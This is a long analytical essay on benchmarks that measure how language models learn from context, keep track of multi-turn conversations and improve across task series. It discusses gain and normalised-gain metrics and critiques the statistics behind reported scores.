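A score of 23.7% sounds as though GPT-5.1 learned about a quarter of the material, but a model gets credit for a task only if it meets every requirement. If a model met each requirement with probability p, independently of the others, it would solve a task with n requirements with probability

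P(solved) = pⁿ

If a model has a 92% chance of meeting each of 17 independent requirements, it has a 24% chance of meeting all of them. This is only an illustration, since real requirements vary in number and difficulty and are not independent, but a model could plausibly meet most of the requirements and still have a low score.

A model may also fail for reasons that have little to do with learning. On the electron task, GPT-5.2 calculated the correct angle but failed because it didn't justify an assumption about the magnetic field or state the units of the position data. *ContextGuard* (2026) treats the benchmark as a test of satisfying strict requirements, and notes that a model may get the main reasoning right but fail on a few scattered details.

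*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) examined where about 17,500 of the benchmark's requirements came from. The task or its context stated 71.6% of them outright, 21.1% followed from what the paper calls validation patterns, and only 2.0% came from implicit examples. So the benchmark tests very little learning from examples and overlaps heavily with instruction following. The tasks can still be hard, and they require more than retrieval. The ferry rulebook also states all six rules outright, but a model has to recognize that they apply and combine them.

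The marking seems fairly reliable. GPT-5.1 grades the answers, and its grades agreed more than 90% of the time with those of two other models. Human checkers also found it more than 90% accurate on a sample of 100 answers. Still, a few per cent of wrong grades could matter when most scores are below 20%. The lack of a human score is a bigger problem, because without one nobody can say how far 23.7% is below human performance. Dou and colleagues point out that the experts who wrote the material can't take the test fairly, and that other people may lack the background to follow it.

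### Newer versions

The launch scores are for models from 2025 and are a poor guide to what current models can do. The newest figures are for a companion test, *CL-bench Life* (2026), which replaces the orderly documents with messy everyday material such as group chats, scattered notes and records of people's activity. In one task, the model must find the largest recurring waste of money in four months of bank statements. According to Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life*, the test has 405 tasks and 5,348 requirements. BestHub's *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Your Daily Life?* reports that twelve models solved 14.5% of the tasks on average, and that the best, GPT-5.5, solved 22.2%.

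These scores are not comparable with those on the original test, because the material is different and probably harder. They also depend on the all-or-nothing rule. When the researchers gave credit for meeting part of the rubric, every model's score rose, but the stronger models stayed ahead. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing models than for judging how much any of them learned.

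Tencent also evaluates its models on its own benchmarks. Its model card, *Hy3 preview*, describes both benchmarks as built from the company's business scenarios and reports that the new model made solid gains in context learning. The card shows that at least one developer now includes this kind of test in its evaluations. But if a developer trains a model on material similar to its own test, the model's score may improve more than its ability to learn from other documents.

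*CLBench-V*, which tests learning from pictures and text together, separately scores three steps that a single solving rate combines: finding the relevant content, learning the new knowledge in it, and applying that knowledge. Of the six models tested, InternVL3.5-30B-A3B was best at the first two steps and Qwen3.5-Plus was best at the third. If a test battery included only one of these scores, the top-ranked model could depend on which one.

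### Material in instalments

All these tests present the documents together with the question or shortly before it. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2026) introduced MemoryAgentBench, which splits long material into pieces and feeds them to the system one at a time, as if in a conversation, before asking questions. The benchmark combines existing long-context datasets with two new ones and divides memory into four abilities.

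Accurate retrieval is finding a particular fact, as in the bicycle question. Long-range understanding is grasping something that runs through the whole text. Selective forgetting is dropping information that has since been replaced, as when page 90 of the rulebook raises the bicycle charge to 5 crowns. Test-time learning is picking up a skill from earlier material and using it on new cases, such as learning from labelled examples how to classify bank customers' requests. None of the systems tested, which included plain long-context models and agents with various memory tools, did well on all four abilities.

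When the ICLR conference reviewed the paper, one reviewer called "test-time learning" a misnomer for learning from a long history. Hu and colleagues replied that their tasks require a system to work out a rule and apply it to new inputs, whereas retrieval fetches a fixed fact. They also showed that systems did significantly worse without the earlier material. Their reply is reasonable up to a point, but in many-shot classification a model may just be copying the label of the most similar example.

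The more serious limitation is that the system receives all its lessons before it takes the test. Hu and colleagues agreed that a fuller test would alternate between the two, with the system answering, getting feedback and updating its memory. They chose two phases because alternating would add noise and make it hard to tell memory failures from reasoning failures. For a model that keeps the whole text in its context, receiving it in instalments is equivalent to receiving one long prompt. Instalments matter mainly for systems that have to decide what to store before they know the questions.

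The selective forgetting task is also somewhat artificial, since it marks the order of its facts with serial numbers. But the results suggest that the difficulty comes at least partly from the length of the history. OpenAI's o4-mini did very well on a 6,000-token version, so it could apply the rule that newer facts replace older ones. Systems struggled when the history was long, and explicitly instructing them to let new facts overwrite old ones helped only marginally.

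### Long-document scores and agent performance

*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models that do well on long-context tests also make good agents, as they should if those tests measured most of what a model needs in a long interaction. The paper compared the scores of ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on three single-turn tests (LongBench v2, HELMET and MRCR) with their scores on its own General AgentBench, which covers web search, coding, reasoning and tool use. Agents in General AgentBench choose from a large common pool of tools, most of which are irrelevant to the task.

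Li and colleagues found consistently weak correlations, especially for coding and tool use. MRCR correlated moderately with the reasoning tasks, which is unsurprising because those tasks consist of calculations from long documents, without tools.

The method makes these results hard to interpret. Li and colleagues correlated the absolute differences between pairs of models, which ignores which model in a pair is better. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, averaged 20 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the long-context tests but almost 13 points lower as an agent. As absolute differences, both gaps are fairly large, so this pair counts towards a positive correlation when it should count against one. The 45 pairs also overlap, because they come from only ten models, and they carry no more information than the ten models do.

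An ordinary correlation between the paper's average scores avoids both problems. It comes to r = 0.46, which is moderate. The usual way to get a margin of error is to convert r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models. With ten models, the 95% interval for r runs from about −0.24 to 0.84. The true relationship could therefore be strong or absent. Any correlation below about 0.63 would be statistically indistinguishable from zero in a sample this small.

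The correlation also depends heavily on single models, rising to 0.70 without Gemini 2.5 Pro and falling to 0.21 without GPT-5. Li and colleagues also ran each task with only the tools designed for it, and those averages have a correlation of 0.69 with the long-context scores, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.92. So long-context ability may predict agent performance fairly well when the agent has only the tools designed for the task, and less well when it has to ignore dozens of irrelevant ones. Ten models are too few to settle this, and models from the same developer are not really independent.

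### Whether one long prompt can replace an interaction

A defender of single-turn tests could answer that the interaction is unnecessary. If a model's weights stay fixed, its next action depends only on its context. A tester could stop an agent after 200 steps, copy its full context into a prompt and ask for step 201. That single-turn test would contain everything the interaction had supplied.

This is correct for any one decision. A single prompt also gives every model the same evidence and makes the test easy to repeat. Dou and colleagues add that benchmarks in which models look things up for themselves rarely show whether a model failed to find the information or failed to learn from it. Supplying the documents removes that ambiguity.

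What changes is where the history comes from. With π for a system's behaviour, h for a history and s for the score on the next decision, the two kinds of test measure different averages:

single-turn score = average of s(π(h)) over histories the tester chose

interactive score = average of s(π(h)) over histories π itself produced

In the ferry example, the prompt said that the passenger was an islander and had missed Friday's boat. A clerk at the ticket office would have to think to ask about both. A clerk who knew all six rules but didn't ask would charge her 34 crowns for the full Sunday fare and the bicycle. A long prompt can include the answers to good questions, but then the tester has already chosen the questions.

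The other difference is that an agent has to work with its own earlier mistakes. If the clerk misreads a rule on Monday and writes the result in the log, Tuesday's decisions are based on that log. About half of the tasks in Tencent's CL-bench come in sequences where later tasks depend on earlier ones, but Dou and colleagues describe the later tasks as relying on the standard solutions to the earlier ones, so a model's mistake on the first task apparently would not carry over to the next. A tester can put mistakes into a prompt on purpose, but they may not be the ones this model would make, or the ones it finds hardest to notice.

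Li and colleagues provide some evidence that a model's own history can lower its performance. They made agents keep working on a task until the accumulated history reached a set length, starting over for each length. On tool-use tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 49% at 64,000 tokens to 30% at 128,000, and DeepSeek V3.2's fell from 48% to 32%, although DeepSeek R1's rose from 36% to 43%. Agents sometimes got a problem right with a short history and wrong with a longer one, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to random variation between runs and partly to the history interfering with previously sound reasoning. Length alone could also explain some of the decline. A tester could separate the effect of length from that of the model's own history by giving the same model an equally long history produced by another agent.

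## Keeping track of a conversation that unfolds over many turns

People rarely put everything a model needs into their first message. They often add missing details after seeing its replies. By the time they give the last detail, the context also holds several of those replies, some of which may be wrong. Many benchmarks now use conversations like this, but few can measure how much the conversation itself lowers a model's score.

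Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge* tests whether a model keeps following an instruction from the first message, connects details from earlier messages, keeps track of several versions of a text, and stays consistent with its earlier replies instead of giving in to the user. The model reads a prepared conversation and writes only the last reply, so this is a single-turn test with many turns in its prompt. A judge model answers one yes-or-no question about the reply, such as whether any of the suggested desserts contain nuts.

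The leaderboard ranks three models from early 2026 joint first: Muse Spark (75.5%), Gemini 3.1 Pro (71.4%) and GPT-5.4 Pro (69.2%). The tasks have no single-message version, so these scores don't show how the models would have done if the user had said everything at once. The test also includes only conversations that at least three of six leading models from 2024 failed, so a low score may just mean that the questions are hard.

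Other benchmarks treat a conversation as a series of small tasks and score each turn separately. These tasks differ from the ones in single-turn benchmarks, so if a model scores 90% on a single-turn benchmark and 70% on a multi-turn one, that doesn't mean conversation lowers its score by 20 points.

### One problem in five pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, made the two kinds of score comparable by using the same tasks for both. The paper was one of the outstanding papers at the ICLR conference in 2026. The researchers took instructions from existing single-turn benchmarks and split each one into pieces, which a simulated user reveals one at a time. One of the problems is about Jay, who is making snowballs:

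- How long will it be until Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
- The fight is with his sister.
- He can make 20 snowballs an hour.
- He wants 60 in total.
- Two of them melt every 15 minutes.

Eight snowballs melt every hour, so Jay gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours. A model that answers after the fourth piece of information will probably say 3 hours, which is correct based on those four pieces. After the fifth, it has to redo the calculation.

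Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulates the user. It has all the pieces and reveals the one that best fits the conversation so far, such as one that answers a question from the tested model. The tested model isn't told that more information is coming. Each time it attempts a full answer, the software grades it, and the conversation ends when an answer is correct or the pieces run out. A model could get up to five tries at the snowball problem, compared with one in the single-turn version.

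Even with this advantage, all 15 models did worse on all six tasks. The tasks were writing code, database queries, tool calls, table captions and summaries, and solving school mathematics problems. Laban and colleagues ran each model ten times on around 100 instructions per task, in more than 200,000 conversations, and found an average drop of 39% relative to each model's own single-turn score. GPT-4.1's score, for example, fell from 91.7% to 70.7% on mathematics and from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries.

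The researchers also put all the pieces into a single message as a bulleted list. Models averaged 95.1% of their performance with the original instruction, so the rewording did little harm. Length is also an unlikely explanation, since most of the tasks fit within 8,000 tokens. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into only two pieces caused a large drop, although these instructions were more complex than average.

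Repeating the information raised scores above those for the ordinary split conversation, but not to the single-message level. This was true both when the user restated all the earlier pieces in every message and when the user said at the end that the earlier answers were wrong and listed everything again. Warning the model that the user might reveal the task gradually raised scores by only about 1%.

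### Lower ability or lower reliability

Because each model attempted each instruction ten times, Laban and colleagues could ask whether it had lost the ability to do the task or just did it less consistently. They defined two measures:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the ten scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

On average, splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. A model's good and bad runs on the same instruction differed by about 50 points. Laban and colleagues conclude that the models mostly became less reliable rather than less able.

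This conclusion depends partly on how the measures work. In four of the six tasks, each answer scores 100 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose a model solves a problem in all ten runs when it gets the full instruction, but in only six when it gets the instruction in pieces. Its aptitude is 100 in both cases, but its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. The same would be true if it solved only three of the ten. On these tasks, the small fall in aptitude means the models could usually still solve a problem in at least a couple of runs out of ten.

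*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) also denies that the models lack the capability, and attributes the drop to a failure to understand what the user wants. Having a second model rewrite the user's messages as one explicit instruction significantly reduced the drop. This fits the evidence that models can do the tasks when the request is clear. But working out a request from scattered messages is part of holding a conversation, so a model that can't do it still has a weakness.

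### Users who change their minds

In the snowball problem, each new message adds to the earlier ones without contradicting them. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested newer models with users who also revise details or switch to a different task. They worked backwards from an existing benchmark problem so that the last turn always leads to the original request and the benchmark's own scoring still works. For example, if the original request was for a restaurant in Brooklyn, the user might first ask for one in New York and later change it to Brooklyn.

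The table shows GPT 5.5's accuracy on four benchmarks, covering school mathematics, database queries, web search and software repair. Each kind of change occurred twice.

| What the user does | GSM8K | BIRD-SQL | BrowseComp+ | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the full task at once | 99.0% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
| Reveals details later | 96.0% | 76% | 46% | 80% |
| Revises details | 97.0% | 77% | 61% | 90% |
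| Switches task | 87.5% | 65% | 62% | 82% |
| Does all three | 80.5% | 71% | 57% | 80% |

On the mathematics problems, late details and revisions lowered scores only a little, while switching tasks lowered them much more. The other columns are noisier, especially the last one, which covers only 50 problems. When a conversation had all three kinds of change, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 2 points on software repair and DeepSeek V3.2 lost none. Three other models, including GPT 5.1, scored zero there. GPT 5.1 often used up the 100 tool calls it was allowed per turn, so its zero is weak evidence that it lost track of what the user wanted.

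Tack and colleagues also asked GPT 5.1 after each turn what the user currently wanted. It was right 96% of the time after two revisions and 82% after two task switches. A person might also be unsure which earlier details still apply after two switches. When the simulated user restated the complete current request at every turn, GPT 5.5's score on database queries with task switches rose from 65% to 75%, still short of 80%. Failing to track the request therefore explains only part of the loss. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *When Users Change Their Minds* that giving models the correct final request improved their performance, but not to its single-turn level.

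*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results on Intent-Eval, a benchmark that reuses 414 of Laban and colleagues' tasks. Splitting the instruction over several turns lowered average accuracy across eight models from 91.7% to 55.4%. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the newest, fell only from 96% to 93% on code but from 94.4% to 43.0% on database queries. Intent-Eval marks only the final reply, whereas Laban and colleagues also gave credit for an earlier correct answer.

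Five of the eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, got either 45 or 46 of the 107 split database tasks right, although they come from different developers and vary widely in size. Something about the test may be lowering all their scores, but it can't be a fixed limit, because extra training raised one of the five, Gemma-4-26B, from 42.1% to 64.5%. The cause could be something the models shared and the training removed, such as how they format the last reply. If so, some of the 36-point average loss has little to do with keeping track of a conversation.

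Intent-Eval also includes users who suggest a change and then reject it. For example, a customer buying four bags asks about buying two, then decides to stay with four. These rejected suggestions lowered accuracy by a further 8.1 points, and more than half of the new errors had the rejected suggestion in the final answer. But putting the suggestion and its rejection into one message with the rest of the task lowered accuracy by almost as much, 7.5 points, so the models' trouble with rejected suggestions seems to have little to do with the number of turns. The drop was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 5, which lost about 2 points in one message and 3 in a conversation.

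### Instructions that have to last

Some instructions apply to every later reply, so following them mainly requires remembering them. *Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Myung, 2026) tested this by telling models to answer in at most five sentences and later asking a question that invites a long answer, such as one about the whole history of the Byzantine Empire. GPT-4o kept to the limit 96% of the time when the limit and the question came in the same message, but 63% of the time when the question came after a conversation on other topics. GPT-4o-mini fell from 93% to 24%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell only from 96% to 89%.

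Myung's two other paired tasks were easier for models to handle over a conversation. In picking the right tool for a request, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed above 96%, though some smaller models fell below 50%. In extracting the final date, time and party size for a restaurant booking, average accuracy fell from 98% to 92%. The booking figure may be slightly off, since people checked only a sample of the answer key. In one example from the paper's table of errors, a customer books for 7 pm and mentions that a friend booked for 6 pm. The table lists 7 pm as the model's mistake and 6 pm as the right answer, which looks reversed.

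Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, tested retention over much longer conversations. The benchmark has 1,400 conversations of 50 turns, with instructions about form and style that the researchers collected from real chats. A judge model checks every reply. The average fall in accuracy across 11 models, from the first turn to the last, depended on how the user gave the instructions:

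- One instruction at the start: 26%
- Three instructions at the start: 38%
- One at the start and two more added later: 63%
- Instructions added or replaced at random: 27%

The 63% exaggerates how much the models forgot, because they had to follow one instruction at the start and three at the end. Even a model that forgot nothing would probably do worse with three. The 26% is a better measure of forgetting, since only the conversation changed.

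When the user replaced an instruction with a new one, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even at turn 41. So the models could still follow new instructions late in a long conversation, but they had more trouble continuing to follow old ones. Accuracy also fell faster after a replacement than it had at the beginning. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model tested, accuracy fell by at most 12% with a single instruction but 25% with three given at the start.

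*One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2026) continues each conversation until the model fails three times in a row, instead of fixing the number of turns. In its benchmark, EvolIF, users change topics, return to old ones and alter their instructions. GPT-5 lasted 19.3 turns on average and followed every instruction on 14.1 of them. Gemini 3 Pro came second with 16.4 turns, 11.4 of them fully correct. The benchmark's stability score, which averages the share of fully correct turns over conversations, was 66.4% for GPT-5 and 60.8% for Gemini 3 Pro.

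All ten models had trouble recovering after a turn in which they broke an instruction. GPT-5 did best, but its next turn was fully correct only 29% of the time. This figure probably understates recovery, because every conversation ends with three straight failures, so at least two failures in each conversation are followed by another. The broken instruction may also still apply on the next turn. For example, a model that can't write exactly the required number of words will fail again, even if it detects its mistake.

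### Holding on to an earlier answer

Laban and colleagues suggested that the drop they found occurred because models answered too early, filled in missing details with assumptions, and then relied too heavily on their own earlier answers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined this reliance more closely in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*. They took conversations that ended in a wrong answer, using only problems that the model solved more than 70% of the time when given all the information at once. They then had GPT-4o classify the cause of each failure. Depending on the setting, it attributed 70% to 90% of the failures to wrong or misleading earlier replies.

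In the snowball problem, for example, a model might keep its answer of 3 hours after learning that snowballs melt, or adjust it slightly instead of starting again. The researchers call this contextual inertia. They also found that a model's final reply was usually very similar to its previous one, to about the same degree whether the final answer was right or wrong. Similarity is harmless when the earlier reasoning was sound, but models reuse good and bad reasoning alike. This evidence is limited because another language model judged both the causes and the similarity.

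The paper's remedy trains a model to answer in a conversation as it would if it had received everything at once. The researchers select conversations where the model does worse than it does with the full instruction. The model then writes several final replies to each conversation, and each reply earns a reward of 1 if it is correct, plus a small bonus proportional to

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here n is the number of tokens in the reply, and each p is the probability the original model would give that token if it were given the full instruction in one message. The paper calls this the single-turn anchor. A reply whose reasoning leads to 3 hours would tend to get a low bonus, because a model told about the melting from the start is unlikely to write it.

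Training only on mathematics raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77.2% to 90.3% on split mathematics problems and from 37.0% to 55.2% on split coding tasks. Training with only the reward for correctness raised it to 83.9% and 47.2%, so the anchor accounted for much of the improvement. The trained models still reused their earlier reasoning when it was good, but did so less when it was bad. The main tests used models with 3 to 7 billion weights, so the method may not help the largest models as much. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) used a similar idea on models with up to 14 billion weights and brought them to 92–100% of their single-turn performance.

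### Two corrections and a right answer

The anchor method treats the single-turn answer as the ideal, and so do tests based on split instructions. They measure

loss = score with all the information in one message − score with the same information spread over several turns

The gain from a stateful run, by contrast, shows what earlier experience adds. A model that makes perfect use of everything the user says will have a loss of about zero. That would be an excellent result, but it wouldn't show whether solving Jay's problem made the model better at the next one. *SEQUOR* instead uses the first turn, when the instruction is still fresh, as its baseline, but it too can only show how well a model preserves what it could already do.

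A correct answer after a user's correction may not show that the model has learned anything. In the ferry example, the islander missed Friday's boat and wants to take a bicycle on Sunday's. Suppose the model gives her the islander discount and quotes 19 crowns. She says there is no discount at weekends, and it quotes 34. She says her missed ticket counts towards the new one, and it quotes 24, which is correct.

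This shows retention, because the third answer still uses the first correction. It also shows adaptation, because the model changed its answer to fit rules it had just learned. It counts as in-context learning under Lampinen and colleagues' broad definition, because the earlier messages helped. But she supplied both missing rules, and a model that had them from the start might have answered 24 immediately. If she had only said "wrong" each time, the third answer could have been a lucky guess. A model with an independent 50% chance on each attempt has an 87.5% chance of being right at least once in three attempts.

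Asking about a second customer would give better evidence. Suppose another islander missed Thursday's boat and wants to take Saturday's without a bicycle. She owes 20 crowns, so the model can't just repeat its last answer, and nobody reminds it of either rule. If it says 20, but gets such questions wrong without the first conversation, it has learned something from the corrections that it can apply to a new case. Laban and colleagues' test can't detect this, because the conversation ends at the model's first right answer.

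## Measuring improvement from one task to the next

If a model gets the second islander's fare right because of the first conversation, it has learned across tasks, meaning that experience with one task has improved its work on a later one. Testing for this requires a series of related tasks and a system that keeps something from each.

### Why a rising score is not enough

Suppose a model prices 40 ferry tickets in a row and gets five of the first ten right and eight of the last ten. Its learning curve rises, but the last ten passengers may have made easier requests. If the requests had become harder, the model could have learned a lot and still had a flat curve. Testers can control for difficulty by averaging results over many random orders, so that hard tasks are as likely to come early as late. But this doesn't work for series that need a fixed order, such as one in which a database changes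 halfway through.

A high average is even weaker evidence of learning, because a strong model might get 35 of the 40 fares right without using the earlier ones.

### Gain and normalised gain

A better method is to compare a stateful run with a stateless run of the same system on the same tasks. The stateful score on task t then has two parts. Let bₜ be what the system would score from a fresh start, and eₜ the effect of its earlier experience:

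stateful score = bₜ + eₜ

stateless score = bₜ

gain = stateful score − stateless score = eₜ

Task difficulty and the system's existing ability are both part of bₜ, so they cancel out. This makes gain usable even when difficulty changes within a series, as in *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), which orders its series of 100 subtasks partly by difficulty. Gain can be negative, for instance if outdated notes mislead the system.

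A system with a high stateless score has little room to improve. Normalised gain adjusts for this by dividing the gain by the room available:

normalised gain = (stateful − stateless) / (maximum − stateless)

The formula was used earlier in physics teaching to measure how much students learn during a course. The table applies it to two imaginary systems on tasks with a maximum score of 1.0.

| System | Stateless score | Stateful score | Gain | Room to improve | Normalised gain |
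|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 7% |
| B | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 40% |

System A has the higher score, but System B learned more. Someone with only a few tasks might still prefer A, but B might be better for someone with hundreds of related tasks.

Small changes, including random ones, have a large effect on normalised gain when a system starts with a high score. A system that rose from 0.90 to 0.95 would have a normalised gain of 50%, more than B's, although it improved by only 0.05. If its score instead fell by 0.05, its normalised gain would be −50%, while the same fall would give B only −8%.

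### The tasks in Continual Learning Bench

Asawa and colleagues designed Continual Learning Bench around gain. They admit a series of tasks only if it meets three criteria:

- **Headroom:** systems start well below the maximum, and general training can't supply the missing knowledge.
- **Shared structure:** the tasks have something in common that a system can discover but that nobody tells it.
- **A way to learn:** earlier tasks produce useful evidence, such as error messages or failed tests.

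A string of questions from an ordinary benchmark would usually fail the second criterion. Two of the paper's authors checked each series, and two or three experts in the field then judged whether it was realistic and whether a system with memory should improve. The benchmark has 301 tasks in six series.

| Series | Tasks | What a system can learn | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which channels exist, including silent ones | More channels become active |
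| Bug fixing | 19 issues | Where the code and tests are | A second project replaces the first |
| Survival estimates | 20 datasets | Which traits predict survival from a fictional disease | Each study measures different traits |
| Database questions | 40 questions | How the tables store their data | A migration after question 20 |
| Poker | 120 hands | How the opponent plays | The opponent changes four times |
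| Sales forecasts | 12 years | How demand grows by product and city | Each year's data covers a different store |

The database holds Amazon product reviews. Asawa and colleagues made it inconsistent, so that electronics prices are whole numbers of cents while other prices are in dollars. One question asks how many verified purchases there are in the electronics data. An agent that has already found the right table and column needs one query, while an agent starting afresh needs two or three. The score for each question is

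1 − (exploratory queries used / 15)

if the answer is correct, and zero otherwise. One query earns 0.93 and three earn 0.80, so an agent can improve its score by learning even if it would have found the right answer anyway.

The migration after question 20 adds a column with the current electronics prices but leaves the old column in place. An agent that keeps using the old column gets outdated prices and no error message. The migration also deletes 30% of one table's original dates.

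### Results for twelve systems

Asawa and colleagues tested five models with six kinds of memory, though not in every combination. "Full history" keeps the whole record in the context for as long as it fits. With a notepad, the model writes its own notes. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step. ACE keeps a playbook that it updates after each task. Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, run one continuous session with compaction.

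The table ranks the systems by normalised gain, averaged over the six series. A normalised score of 0% is GPT-5.4's result without memory, and 100% is the maximum.

| Memory | Model | Normalised gain | Normalised score | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | 22.3% ± 4.1 | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | 19.0% ± 7.1 | $38.6 |
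| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | 15.1% ± 6.4 | $18.3 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% ± 4.1 | 10.2% ± 4.4 | $49.6 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | 3.5% ± 5.7 | $31.5 |
| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% ± 3.8 | 8.0% ± 4.7 | $7.6 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 6.6% | $27.2 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% ± 3.0 | −0.2% ± 3.4 | $13.3 |
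| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | 4.6% ± 2.7 | $62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | 8.0% ± 3.3 | $14.3 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% ± 3.8 | −5.6% ± 4.1 | $15.2 |

These figures are from the paper. The public leaderboard that Asawa and colleagues maintain has slightly different figures for most systems. Claude Code and Sonnet 4.6 with full history share the top gain on the leaderboard, 24.1%. The largest difference is for GPT-5.4 with a notepad, which has a gain of 15.6% on the leaderboard and 7.8% in the paper.

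The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals. The interval for first place runs from 21.8% to 29.0% and overlaps those of the next four systems, so the exact order of the top five is uncertain. The gap between first place and the bottom four is much clearer.

The best system achieved about a quarter of the maximum improvement. This makes the systems look worse than they are, because no learner could reach the maximum on some of the series. For example, a perfect score on the database questions would require answering the first one without any exploratory queries. The leaderboard's hosts are working on a human score for some series, but none is available for comparison yet.

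Almost half of the best system's average normalised gain comes from sales forecasting. The paper's totals imply a gain of 71% on that series and between 3% and 25% on each of the others. Without the sales series, the average would fall from 25.4% to about 16%. In that series, the company deletes the previous year's data each time, but a stateful agent can keep copies, so it can forecast from several years of data while a stateless agent has only one. Some of this gain is better described as retention, although the agent still has to combine the data sensibly.

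Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems, but their results only partly support this. Full history clearly beat the notepad with Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but Mem0 matched it with GPT-5.4 at the same cost, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with a notepad. A safer conclusion is that no memory system clearly beat the full history. *SCLATE* (2026) reports something similar from tests of ten models. Every memory set-up beat having no memory, but adding a separate memory system gave a lower score than the agent software's own memory in 11 of 50 comparisons. Much longer series of tasks could favour memory systems, since a full history eventually outgrows the context window.

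Keeping notes sometimes made performance much worse. At poker, Sonnet 4.6 won a total of 317 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) without memory, 340 with its full history, and only 115 with a notepad. So something about the notes made it play worse.

Asawa and colleagues describe one common failure as rigidity. Systems formed wrong beliefs early and struggled to give them up, even after feedback that their answers were wrong. But in one of the paper's detailed examples, an agent made the opposite mistake and let a small change in its score outweigh years of evidence. After scoring 0.945 on a sales forecast, it decided that it had overestimated demand for a king-size bed frame in New York, and predicted flat sales of about 228 a year. When its score slipped to 0.936, it switched to growth of 16% a year and forecast sales of 580 by the fifth year.

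### Stability and plasticity

A system that learns over a long period has to take in new information (plasticity) without losing what it already knows (stability), and improving one often weakens the other. In a neural network, for instance, training on a new task can overwrite the weights that an old task relied on. Storing experience as text avoids this, but Hu, Long and Wang (2026), in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, found that old and new experiences still conflict because they compete for space in the context when the system retrieves them.

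Asawa and colleagues split normalised gain into two parts that add up to the whole:

normalised gain = stability + plasticity

They divide each series into stages, such as the hands against one poker opponent. Stability is the part of the gain that comes from the first task of each stage, when the system can draw only on its experience of earlier stages. Plasticity is the part that comes from all the other tasks, when the system has also had some feedback in the current stage. They weight each part by its number of tasks.

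Learning was most stable for Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad and most plastic for full history and Claude Code. ACE and GPT-5.4 with full history had almost no stability, so nearly all their gain came after they had seen part of the current stage. Two systems with similar gains could therefore suit different jobs. A company that often changes its software might prefer the more plastic one, unless it also needs the system to remember older arrangements.

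The split between stability and plasticity is only approximate. Suppose an agent recognises a former poker opponent on the second hand and returns to a strategy that worked before. The agent is using old knowledge, but this counts as plasticity because it didn't happen on the first hand. Stability also depends only on the first task of each stage, so one lucky hand can affect it noticeably.

### First successes and winning streaks

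*EvaLearn* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures learning across tasks with 648 problems arranged into 182 sequences of seven. Each sequence contains one type of problem, such as sliding-tile puzzles or summaries. After each answer, the model being tested receives feedback from a judge model and keeps it for the next problem. Besides overall accuracy, the researchers recorded how early in a sequence the model first succeeded and how many problems it solved in a row.

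A model could do well on both of these measures without learning, although they seem to capture how quickly and how reliably it learns. OpenAI's o3-mini had an overall accuracy of 64.8%. It first succeeded at position 1.57 on average, and its longest streak averaged 3.42 problems. A model with a 64.8% chance of solving each problem would, on average, first succeed at position 1.54 and have a longest streak of about 3.2. Accuracy alone could therefore explain nearly all of o3-mini's result on both measures. Dou and colleagues later added a measure of the first learned success, which discounts what the model already knew.

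The comparison with independent attempts is more useful because it measures a form of gain. o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 had similar accuracy on independent attempts, but working through the sequences with feedback raised o3-mini's from 54.3% to 64.8% and lowered DeepSeek-R1's from 55.7% to 46.4%. Of the nine models in *EvaLearn*, five improved and four got worse. All nine date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are more useful as evidence about the method than about current models.

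A negative gain can come from a general difficulty with longer prompts, so DeepSeek-R1's decline may not mean that it learned the wrong lessons. Its developers had already found that examples in the prompt lowered its performance and advised users to leave them out.

### A control for good advice, and human players

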